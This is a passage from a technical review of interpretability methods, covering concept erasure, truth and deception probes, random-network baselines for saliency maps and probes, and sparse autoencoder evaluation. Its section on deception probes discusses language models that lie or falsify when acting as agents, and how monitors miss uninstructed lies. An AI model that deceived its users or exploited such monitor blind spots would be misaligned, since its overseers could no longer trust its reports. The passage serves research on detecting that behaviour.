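In BERT's last layer, the iterative method of Elazar and colleagues had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78, so R was 0.46. A gradient-based method that replaced one value with the other was more complete but less selective, scoring 0.89 and 0.40. The best method, AlterRep, scored 1.00 and 0.72. It uses the same classifiers as the iterative method but pushes the activations to the other side of each classifier's boundary instead of deleting the directions. No method was reliable in every layer, and making any of them stronger eventually reduced its selectivity.

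Canby and colleagues think that erasure may be flawed in principle. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives a natural counterpart to the original sentence, but no English sentence has a subject without number. Erasing number therefore produces activations that match no possible input, and the probes that judged them were not trained on anything similar. Some of the low completeness may therefore be an error in the measurement.

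### Probes for truth and deception

Researchers have applied the same tools to the more consequential question of whether a language model's output is true or deceptive. They usually report the AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair in the wrong order.

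*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect from the fourth layer on. On negated versions of the same statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they classed true statements as false and false ones as true. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both the simple and the negated statements. This fits the finding of *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation.

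Evidence on whether truth probes transfer between subjects is mixed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) tested three models on several question-answering datasets and found that probes generally failed on new tasks. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes transferred well among five types of truth, but a probe trained on one kind of lying scored about 0.28 on those five. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on each, so a shared direction exists, though training on a single kind of example may not find it.

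A deception probe's performance depends heavily on how researchers elicit its training examples. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained one on factual statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. Its AUROC was above 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading, but it sometimes flagged honest answers. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to another model, Gemma 2 9B, and found an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten datasets. The AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the model was told to lie, but only 0.374 on a dataset that pressured the model to contradict facts it could otherwise state correctly. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in performance.

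Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) searched for confounds most directly, in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, which answered factual questions first as an ordinary assistant and then as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Most earlier probes separated the true answers from the false ones well. But the true answers all followed the assistant's prompt and the false ones a character's, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues then placed both kinds of answer after the character's prompt.

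They also tested whether probes can distinguish truth from instruction-following. In one dataset, the prompt asks for a sum and requires the answer in square brackets. The correct answer is in round brackets and the wrong answer is in square ones, so only the wrong answer follows the formatting instruction. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training examples | Separate prompts | Shared prompt | Truth against instruction |
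|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data separated truth from obedience by design, so its perfect score in the final column is unsurprising. The shared-prompt result is better evidence that removing this confound helps. Other confounds probably remain, since on Gemma 4 the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of their confound tests but scored 0.171 with the shared prompt.

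The disagreement is partly about what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts the answers the model gives as an ordinary assistant. A probe that tracks the character's beliefs fails by this definition, but it might suit a researcher who wants to know whether the character is sincere.

### Useful detectors

A probe can be useful without explaining a network. Joshi and colleagues describe a shift towards "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers aim for success on a measurable proxy instead of an understanding of the network's internals. A deception monitor built this way needs activations that predict deception, whether or not the model uses them. Natarajan and colleagues give this approach some support. They found that probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, and they therefore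 recommend choosing a probe for a specific threat over looking for a universal one. Ravichander and colleagues also accept probes as a way to learn what information a representation offers to later systems.

This defence answers the objection that decodable information may be unused, but confounds still matter, because a detector that relies on one will fail when conditions change. For example, the detectors in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) had overall scores of 0.94 and 0.98 for two sizes of Llama, and they recognised lies the models were instructed to tell almost perfectly. At the threshold in use, they flagged only 9 and 2 per cent of the lies the models told without instruction. The paper does not treat this as strong evidence of a broken detector, because the missed lies were subtle, but a safety monitor would have to catch uninstructed lies.

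A probe with a high AUROC can also have a poor detection rate at the threshold a developer would choose. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a study of AI agents that use software tools, a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, it caught 56.8 per cent of the runs that involved falsification. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1 per cent, it caught 18.9 per cent. If a monitor with a detection rate of 56.8 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent checked 100,000 cases, 100 of them deceptive, it would catch about 57 of the deceptive cases and raise about 2,000 false alarms. That might still be worthwhile if a person or another model could check the alarms cheaply. *AgentDecept* recommends probes as one source of evidence among several.

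Developers would need realistic test cases to know these rates in advance. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors often fail to transfer from one type of lie to another, particularly when the transcript alone does not reveal the lie. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples of strategic deception they can label with confidence, and that the proposed workarounds are valuable but insufficient on their own. Until such examples exist, a developer can measure how well a probe detects instructed lies and role-play, but not how well it would detect strategic deception.

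## Untrained networks as a baseline

For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. Using an analysis common at the time, they found a cluster of significant activity in the salmon's brain cavity.

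The analysis covered 8,064 small cubes of the scan, called voxels, and tested each one for a difference in signal between the photographs and the rest periods. At a threshold of p < 0.001, we should expect about eight voxels to pass by chance. Sixteen passed. (Noise in neighbouring voxels is correlated, so false positives tend to come in clumps.)

Bennett and colleagues then corrected for multiple comparisons in two ways. The first limits the probability of any false positive among all the tests. Its simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. This is too strict when neighbouring voxels are correlated, so they used a method that accounts for the correlation. The second limits the expected share of false positives among the reported results. No voxel was significant after either correction, even when they relaxed the limit to 25 per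 cent.

In the full paper, Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 relevant studies from 2008 in *NeuroImage* made such corrections, but only 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session did. They also warned that correction does not fix the related error of selecting voxels for their strong correlation with a task and then reporting that correlation as the result. A researcher who picks the layer with the most accurate probe and then reports that probe's accuracy on the same data makes the same mistake.

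In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) repeated the salmon experiment on a version of BERT with random weights. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and correlated the principal components of each layer's activations with whether the sentence was positive or negative. Some of the correlations had p-values below 0.05, though a correction for multiple comparisons would remove these. A probe trained on the random activations also did better than guessing, and the correction would not remove that result.

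The probe's success need not be due to chance, because a network with random weights still gives each word a fixed starting vector. The word "terrible" shifts the average vector of the sentences that contain it in a similar way each time, and a probe can learn to recognise the shift. A random network's activations therefore contain information about its input, unlike the dead salmon's brain, which contained none about the photographs. This means that comparing a result with guessing cannot show that training produced it. Researchers can test whether training mattered by applying the same method to untrained networks.

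### Attribution maps on random networks

One of the best-known comparisons of this kind concerned attribution maps, which give each part of an input a score for how much it mattered to the output. For an image, researchers usually display the scores as a heat map. The simplest attribution map is the gradient. If S is the network's score for the class "bird" and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the map's value at that pixel is

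∂S/∂xᵢ

which is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel gets brighter. For a model with two inputs and S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the map is simply (w₁, w₂). Gradient maps of large networks look noisy, and researchers have developed several alternatives:

- Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank one and the real one, then multiplies it by the difference between the two.
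- Guided backpropagation calculates the gradient layer by layer from the output back to the pixels, but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU.
- Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, whose channels roughly record where in the image certain patterns occur. It weights each channel by its average gradient, adds the channels up and keeps the positive part.
- SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image.

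In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They took a classifier trained on photographs and replaced its weights with random ones in 17 steps, starting with the last layers and working back to the first. After each step they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. In a second test, they compared maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks that had memorised shuffled labels. If a map explains how a network relates images to labels, it should change in both tests.

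Randomizing the weights changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps. Maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same even when every weight was random, and so did those from guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together. For gradient × input and integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the absolute values stayed similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several more randomization steps.

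The outline remains because these two methods multiply by the input. In MNIST's pictures of digits, the background pixels are zero, so gradient × input scores them zero in any network, and only the digit's pixels can have nonzero scores. Convolution also produces structure without training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single random filter applied to 3 × 3 patches of the image. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the map shows edges.

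An edge detector, a standard image-processing program that uses no trained model, produced pictures very similar to some of the maps. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that a convincing map may give no information about the network, and that methods that fail the tests cannot help developers find faults in a model.

### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images confounded these results. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map of a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map of a random network may well do so too. The two maps can therefore look alike even if the method is sensitive to the network.

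They designed tasks in which the right answer lay elsewhere. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise the altered images. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. In a third, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. The maps from guided backpropagation now differed clearly between trained and random networks. In the photograph task, the random network's map covered both pictures, while the trained network's covered only the relevant one.

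This evidence relies on judging example maps by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned about, but here the correct answer was known. It refutes the strong claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. It does not help someone with a single map of an ordinary photograph tell whether a random network would have produced the same map. Yona and Greenfeld also identified a weakness in the test itself, which gave no reason to prefer either the plain gradient or guided backpropagation because both passed on their tasks.

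A second group of critics examined how researchers compare the maps. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that pure noise gets an excellent score. One common measure, the structural similarity index, compares two maps A and B patch by patch and includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance between the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. If the covariance cannot be negative, this factor is smallest when the covariance is zero, as it is on average for independent noise. A method that produced a fresh random map every time would therefore appear highly sensitive to the network's weights. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason they do so well.

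Binder and colleagues also found that the test gave different results from another way of judging maps. They covered parts of an image with a blurred copy and checked whether the prediction changed most where the map showed the most importance. Guided backpropagation did much better on this second test than the gradient, gradient × input or integrated gradients. This does not show which test is right, because a map that always marks the edges of the main object could also score well if that object determines the label.

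Their third argument concerns networks in which only the upper layers are random. Such a network computes g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower layers and g is the random upper ones. If φ(x) does not depend on the surface of a lake, the output cannot depend on it either, whatever g is, so a faithful map should give that surface a low score both before and after g is randomised. Networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, preserve even more information. In one such classifier, the class scores before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated. These arguments explain why a good map might change only a little, but they do not justify a map that stays the same when all the weights are random.

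Later results confirm that the choice of similarity measure can change the conclusion. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image model with a built-in attribution map. Randomising all the model's parameters produced new maps with a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the old ones, which suggests that the maps had barely changed. But the rank correlation was negative, and the overlap between the most important tenth of the image in the old and new maps was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Measures can disagree like this when all the values in the maps are positive and close together. For example, the maps (1.0, 1.2, 1.4) and (1.4, 1.2, 1.0) rank three regions in opposite orders, but their cosine similarity is 0.96.

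Researchers still use the test, often with these problems in mind. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises every layer and reports two measures of similarity, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease, SmoothGrad's maps highlighted the diseased spots on leaves more often than Grad-CAM's did. But after the classifier's final layer was randomised, SmoothGrad's maps had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the originals, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM's. The paper therefore warns that much of SmoothGrad's map reflects the image rather than what the classifier learned.

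Critics and defenders agree that a map which never depends on the network cannot explain it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes passing the randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient.

### A test for any method

Méloux and colleagues extend the comparison to every method that produces a score, such as a probe's accuracy. They point to earlier reports of plausible explanations for random networks from attribution maps, probes and sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite activations as sums of learned directions). Their test has three steps:

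1. Apply the method to the trained network and record the score.
2. Randomise the network B times, apply the same method to each random network and record those scores.
3. Compute p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least as high) / (B + 1).

If 2 out of 99 random networks match or beat the trained one, p is 3/100, or 0.03.

The added ones count the trained network as a member of the group. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 networks, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). Without the added ones, a researcher whose trained network beat all 20 random ones would report a p-value of zero, which 20 comparisons cannot justify.

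In the first version of the paper, Méloux and colleagues applied the test to BERT with 20 random reinitialisations. For sentiment, they averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 film-review sentences and trained a linear probe at every layer. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random networks at any layer. For parts of speech, they trained probes on the activations of single words from 500 sentences, and only the middle layers passed the test.

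A layer can fail the test and still contain the information. A word's identity often determines its part of speech, and random layers preserve much of that identity, so the trained layers have little room to do better. BERT may also have learned something about sentiment despite the sentiment result. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and with so few comparisons, one random network that scores well by chance is enough to make a layer fail.

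The number of random networks limits what the test can establish. With B = 20 the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer passes at the 5 per cent level only if the trained network beats all 20. BERT has 12 layers. If training had made no difference anywhere, we should still expect 12/21, or about 0.6, of a layer to pass. A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to

0.05 / 12 = 1/240

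and 1/(B + 1) is that small only if B is at least 239. With 20 random networks, the middle layers could not have passed the corrected test for parts of speech however accurate their probes were. The revised version of November 2026 uses 100 random networks, which brings the smallest p-value down to about 0.0099, still more than twice the corrected threshold.

Researchers who cannot test 239 random networks can compare the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network they do test. This is a single test, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons, but it shows only that some layer does better than chance would explain. Gröger and colleagues used a similar method to account for searching over pairs of layers when they calibrated similarity scores.

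Random weights require no training, so saving compute is rarely a good reason to use only one random network. Using several helps because results can vary a great deal between seeds. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) describes representations using simplicial complexes, which are structures built from points, lines, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. For one architecture, 5 of the 12 complexes from untrained networks were larger than the trained network's complex for the same inputs. A researcher with only one random network could have concluded either that training enlarges these complexes or that it shrinks them, depending on which network they drew.

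### What a null model keeps and destroys

Full randomisation is only one null model. Others remove some of the structure that could explain a result and keep the rest, so each comparison tests a different explanation.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | The link between activations and labels |
| All weights random | The architecture and the statistics of the inputs | Everything the network learned, including its word vectors |
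| Layers random, word vectors kept | The architecture, the inputs and the trained word vectors | What the layers learned |
| Random rotation of the activations | Distances and angles between activation vectors | The part played by individual units |
| Partly trained network | What the network learned early in training | What it learned later |

A null model that preserves too little of the original experiment is easy to beat. In the sentiment experiment, shuffling the labels would reduce the probes to guessing, even on a random network, so researchers using this baseline would credit BERT with information that any network passes on. A null model can also preserve too much. Rotating a layer's activations doesn't change a linear probe's score, because rotating the probe's coefficients to match gives the same predictions, so the original activations can never beat this baseline. Rotation is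 useful for testing claims about individual units.

The experiment on place names shows how much this choice matters. Méloux and colleagues trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that a probe accounts for. According to the revised version of their paper, probes on the word vectors alone, before any layer had processed them, reached 0.45. Passing the vectors through random layers lowered this to 0.38.

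The model's trained word vectors already contain much of the geography, so a researcher who compared the model only with guessing might credit its layers with building a map of the world. A null model that keeps these word vectors but randomizes the layers provides a baseline for measuring what the trained layers add. The trained model was slightly ahead of this baseline in the early layers and clearly ahead by the final ones. This result supports a more modest claim about the layers than the raw score suggests.

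Word vectors explain other results from random networks too. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched three language models for activation dimensions that signal particular concepts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84, and versions with random weights scored 0.60 to 0.68. The paper attributes the random versions' above-chance scores to similarities between word vectors, which random layers pass on.

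Some null models alter the reference that a neural network is compared with. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) checks whether a biological model's attributions match a known gene regulatory network. A few genes have many connections, and attributions might match the known network just by favouring those genes. The paper therefore also compares the attributions with 999 rewired versions of the network, in which every gene keeps its number of incoming and outgoing connections. If the attributions match the known network better than the rewired ones, the match must depend on which genes are connected to which.

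Other null models change the input. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, kept the trained network and replaced one part of an image with plausible generated content. In a photograph of two impalas, the network gave "impala" a probability of 0.904. Replacing the left animal lowered this only to 0.898, but replacing the right one lowered it to 0.307. LIME, a popular attribution method, had picked out the left one. Burns and colleagues developed a test that uses the same formula for p, with altered inputs instead of random networks, and corrects for the number of parts tested. It measures which parts of this image affected this network's output, which a comparison with untrained networks cannot show.

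### A low bar

Probes on untrained networks sometimes score as well as, or better than, probes on trained ones. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) used probes to classify patients' recordings, comparing models pretrained on recordings of brain activity with copies that had random weights. On one task, the pretrained model scored far higher than its random copy, with an AUROC of 0.767 against 0.574. On another, a different model tied with its random copy, at 0.836 against 0.835, although the comparison used only one random seed. In a further comparison, the random copy scored higher, averaging 0.667 against the pretrained model's 0.570. Without the random baseline, the 0.836 on the second task would have looked like evidence that the model had learned something about the patients' condition from pretraining.

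The test is good at exposing such cases, but passing it establishes little. Its null hypothesis is that the trained network's score comes from the same distribution as the scores of random networks. Training changes nearly everything in a network, so researchers can often expect this hypothesis to be false before they run the test. A small p-value then shows only that training raised the score. The size of the difference is more informative. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which uses language models to predict people's brain responses to language, therefore calls its random-weight models "a matched reference, not a permutation null". Comparing the trained models with them shows how much training adds to what the architecture, tokenization and fitted predictor achieve without it.

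Passing the test also does not rule out a confound. For example, a probe meant to detect refusal may be detecting words about weapons instead. Even if the probe does detect the intended property, passing the test does not show that the network uses it.

A failed test can still be informative. If trained and random convolutional networks both respond strongly to edges, the finding about the trained network is still true, but the architecture is enough to explain it. Adebayo and colleagues accepted that a saliency map that ignores the weights could tell researchers something about the architecture. It is a mistake to present such a map as an account of what the network learned.

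Méloux and colleagues call removing these false positives "a low bar". They regard it as a first step, because several incompatible explanations of the same trained network may all beat the random baseline.

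## Naming neurons and learned features

With a probe, researchers start with a property, such as sentiment, and search the activations for it. They can also start with a single unit and ask what it responds to. They usually run the network on a large collection of texts, find the ones that activate the unit most, and look for what they have in common. If the top ten texts are all about baseball, they might call the unit a baseball neuron.

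The name is then based on a small and extreme part of the unit's behaviour. Suppose the unit is active on 5,000 of 200,000 sentences. The top ten are 0.2 per cent of those 5,000, and the others may be about sport in general or have no particular topic. Researchers also cannot tell from the top ten how many baseball sentences leave the unit inactive, or what would activate it in other texts.

### One neuron with several names

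In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that different datasets can each suggest a clear but different name for the same neuron. They recorded BERT's final-layer vector for each of 624,712 sentences from four datasets. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 was most active on those about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with a date and described a historical event. In novels, they described people taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

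To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top sentences or random ones. Two people judged each set. Some of the top sentences came from random directions, which are randomly weighted combinations of neurons.

| Ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% | 8% |
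| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% |

The patterns were mostly real, since random sets of sentences seldom contained one. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a pattern in the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly is not evidence that the neuron has any special role. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

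Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest out in a given direction differ from one dataset to another. The annotators also contributed, because some saw patterns far more readily than others.

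Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each dataset into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent across the groups. Within a single dataset, 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7 per cent by chance. Only 1.9 per cent of pairs showed it in all four datasets, which is still far more than chance would produce, but most of the trends in one dataset did not carry over to the rest.

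*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its method may avoid the illusion. It studies neurons that promote one particular next token and draws its examples from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets. Each neuron's top examples came from at least two of these datasets. Using a varied collection addresses the problem of neuron 221 well, but it does not help with weaker activations, which the paper leaves for later work.

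### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because a network represents more concepts than it has units. It gives each concept its own direction in activation space, and only a few concepts are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to find these directions. It takes an activation vector x and computes

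z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector z contains one activation for each feature and is usually many times longer than x. The function f sets negative or small values to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a weighted sum of the directions of the active features, plus a constant. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

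The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant λ, and it discourages the SAE from using many features at once.

Suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can write x as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. Both are exact, but the feature activations add up to 7 in one case and 5 in the other, so the loss favours the single feature. That is the right answer if the network treats (0.6, 0.8) as one concept. If the network was combining two separate concepts that often occur together, it is the wrong one. The loss cannot settle which, because it does not depend on what the network does with x next. (SAEs that start from different random weights can also learn different features from the same data.)

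Several designs limit the number of active features more directly. TopK keeps the k largest activations for each input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more features than others. JumpReLU removes every activation below a learned threshold.

### Automated names and their scores

An SAE can have more than 100,000 features, so researchers have language models name them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical procedure:

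1. Collect up to 15 of the texts that activate a feature most, and ask a language model for a short description of what they share.
2. Assemble 50 other texts that activate the feature, at various strengths, and 50 random texts that do not.
3. Give the description to a second copy of the language model and ask it which of the 100 texts activate the feature.

The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing would give about 0.5. This test improves on reading the top ten because it includes weaker activations, but names that are too broad can still score highly. Suppose a feature responds only to baseball and the language model names it "sport". All 50 activating texts fit the name. If 2 per cent of random texts are about other sports, the name leads to about one error among the other 50, and the score is 0.99. On a collection of sports reports, the same name would wrongly predict that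 the feature activates on every report about football or tennis.

Names can also be too broad in ways that random texts would rarely expose. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature named for mentions of living rooms. It detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the texts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Other names were wrong. One feature picked out Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989 but was automatically described as responding to the names of researchers and scientific authors.

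The usual way of averaging the scores is also a problem because it gives every feature equal weight, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in a March 2025 report. If 1 per cent of an SAE's features are uninterpretable but account for half of all feature activations, they barely affect the average. The researchers tried weighting each score by how often the feature is active.

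### Naming scores on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the comparison with untrained networks to SAEs. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and three randomised versions of each. The first had the model's original weights from before training, the second had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and the third kept the trained word vectors but randomised everything else. As a control, they ran the trained model but replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared.

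For each SAE, they had a language model name 100 features and then tested the names. They mostly used fuzzing, in which a language model judges whether the tokens marked in a text fit the feature's description. On the largest model, the AUROC scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. On the smallest models, the trained version had a clearer advantage. An earlier study of single-layer transformers had also found that naming scores separated trained from random networks.

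Random layers preserve a good deal of what an SAE looks for. If an activation vector is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

This is a sum with the same sparse coefficients z but new directions. An SAE on a random network can therefore still find features for individual words, and "the word *bank*" is an easy name to verify. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, but leave open which effect matters more.

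The features in the trained and random models did differ. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how a feature's activation was spread over different tokens, with 0 bits for a feature that responds to only one. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it was generally lower, and the features did not become more complex with depth. The naming scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that a high average naming score does not show that SAEs have found meaningful features in trained models, not that SAEs fail to find them.

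### Synthetic data with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation vector by summing a random selection of them, about 20 on average. They then trained four SAE designs, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number of active ones. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average vector.

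When all the true features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a hierarchical design called Matryoshka explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK direction, whereas TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of all the features.

In real models, some features are much more common than others. When feature frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 300,000, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. SAEs miss rare features because a feature's contribution to the average error in the training loss is roughly proportional to its frequency. The most common feature here counts about 20,000 times as much as the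 rarest, so an SAE can neglect thousands of rare features with almost no increase in its loss. Those may be the features that matter to someone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions. They also conclude that its advantage is an artefact of simple synthetic data, since TopK did not stand out in their later tests on language models. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because the later tests use scores that, by their own argument, cannot show whether an SAE has found the true features. TopK also did best on another synthetic benchmark in which the features were correlated. With 20 active features, the average similarity between a true feature and the nearest learned one was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others.

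### Partly frozen baselines

On real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three versions that could learn only in part:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions of the features are random and stay fixed. The SAE learns only when to activate them.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
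- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine which inputs activate a feature are random and fixed. The SAE learns activation thresholds and directions.

They used four tests: explained variance, the naming score, sparse probing and causal editing. In sparse probing, they chose the single feature that best separated texts with and without a concept, and trained a probe on that feature alone. In causal editing, they moved feature values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its other answers about the city, such as which language people speak there. The editing score is the average of these two kinds of success.

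The best baselines came close to the trained SAE, scoring 0.87 against its 0.90 for naming, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing, though no single baseline achieved all three scores. These results are for a BatchTopK SAE in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
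| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder did well on probing but poorly on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Across two models, three layers and two designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 of 30 and on editing in 20 of 30. Each comparison used only three random seeds, so some real differences probably went undetected. Training therefore improves these scores, though often only slightly.

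The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the starting one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen SAE has practically no chance of matching a given true direction exactly, but its directions can still move substantially towards one during training. When they raised the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, the probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

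The naming score depends on when a feature is active, which the SAE can still learn with either kind of frozen decoder. The frozen encoder is a stricter test of names because random weights determine what its features respond to. Only about 30 per cent of those features scored above 0.7, though that is still a notable share given the random weights.

When trained features score about the same as a baseline's, they may be no better, or the score may be unable to detect the improvement. The editing results illustrate the second possibility. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0 for changing the country and about 1 for preserving the language, for an average of about 0.5. In layer 19 of the same model, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51, trained or not, so the tie there is not evidence about whether training improved the features. In the synthetic experiment, by contrast, the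 true features were known, and three SAE designs missed most of them, though the common features they did find were real.

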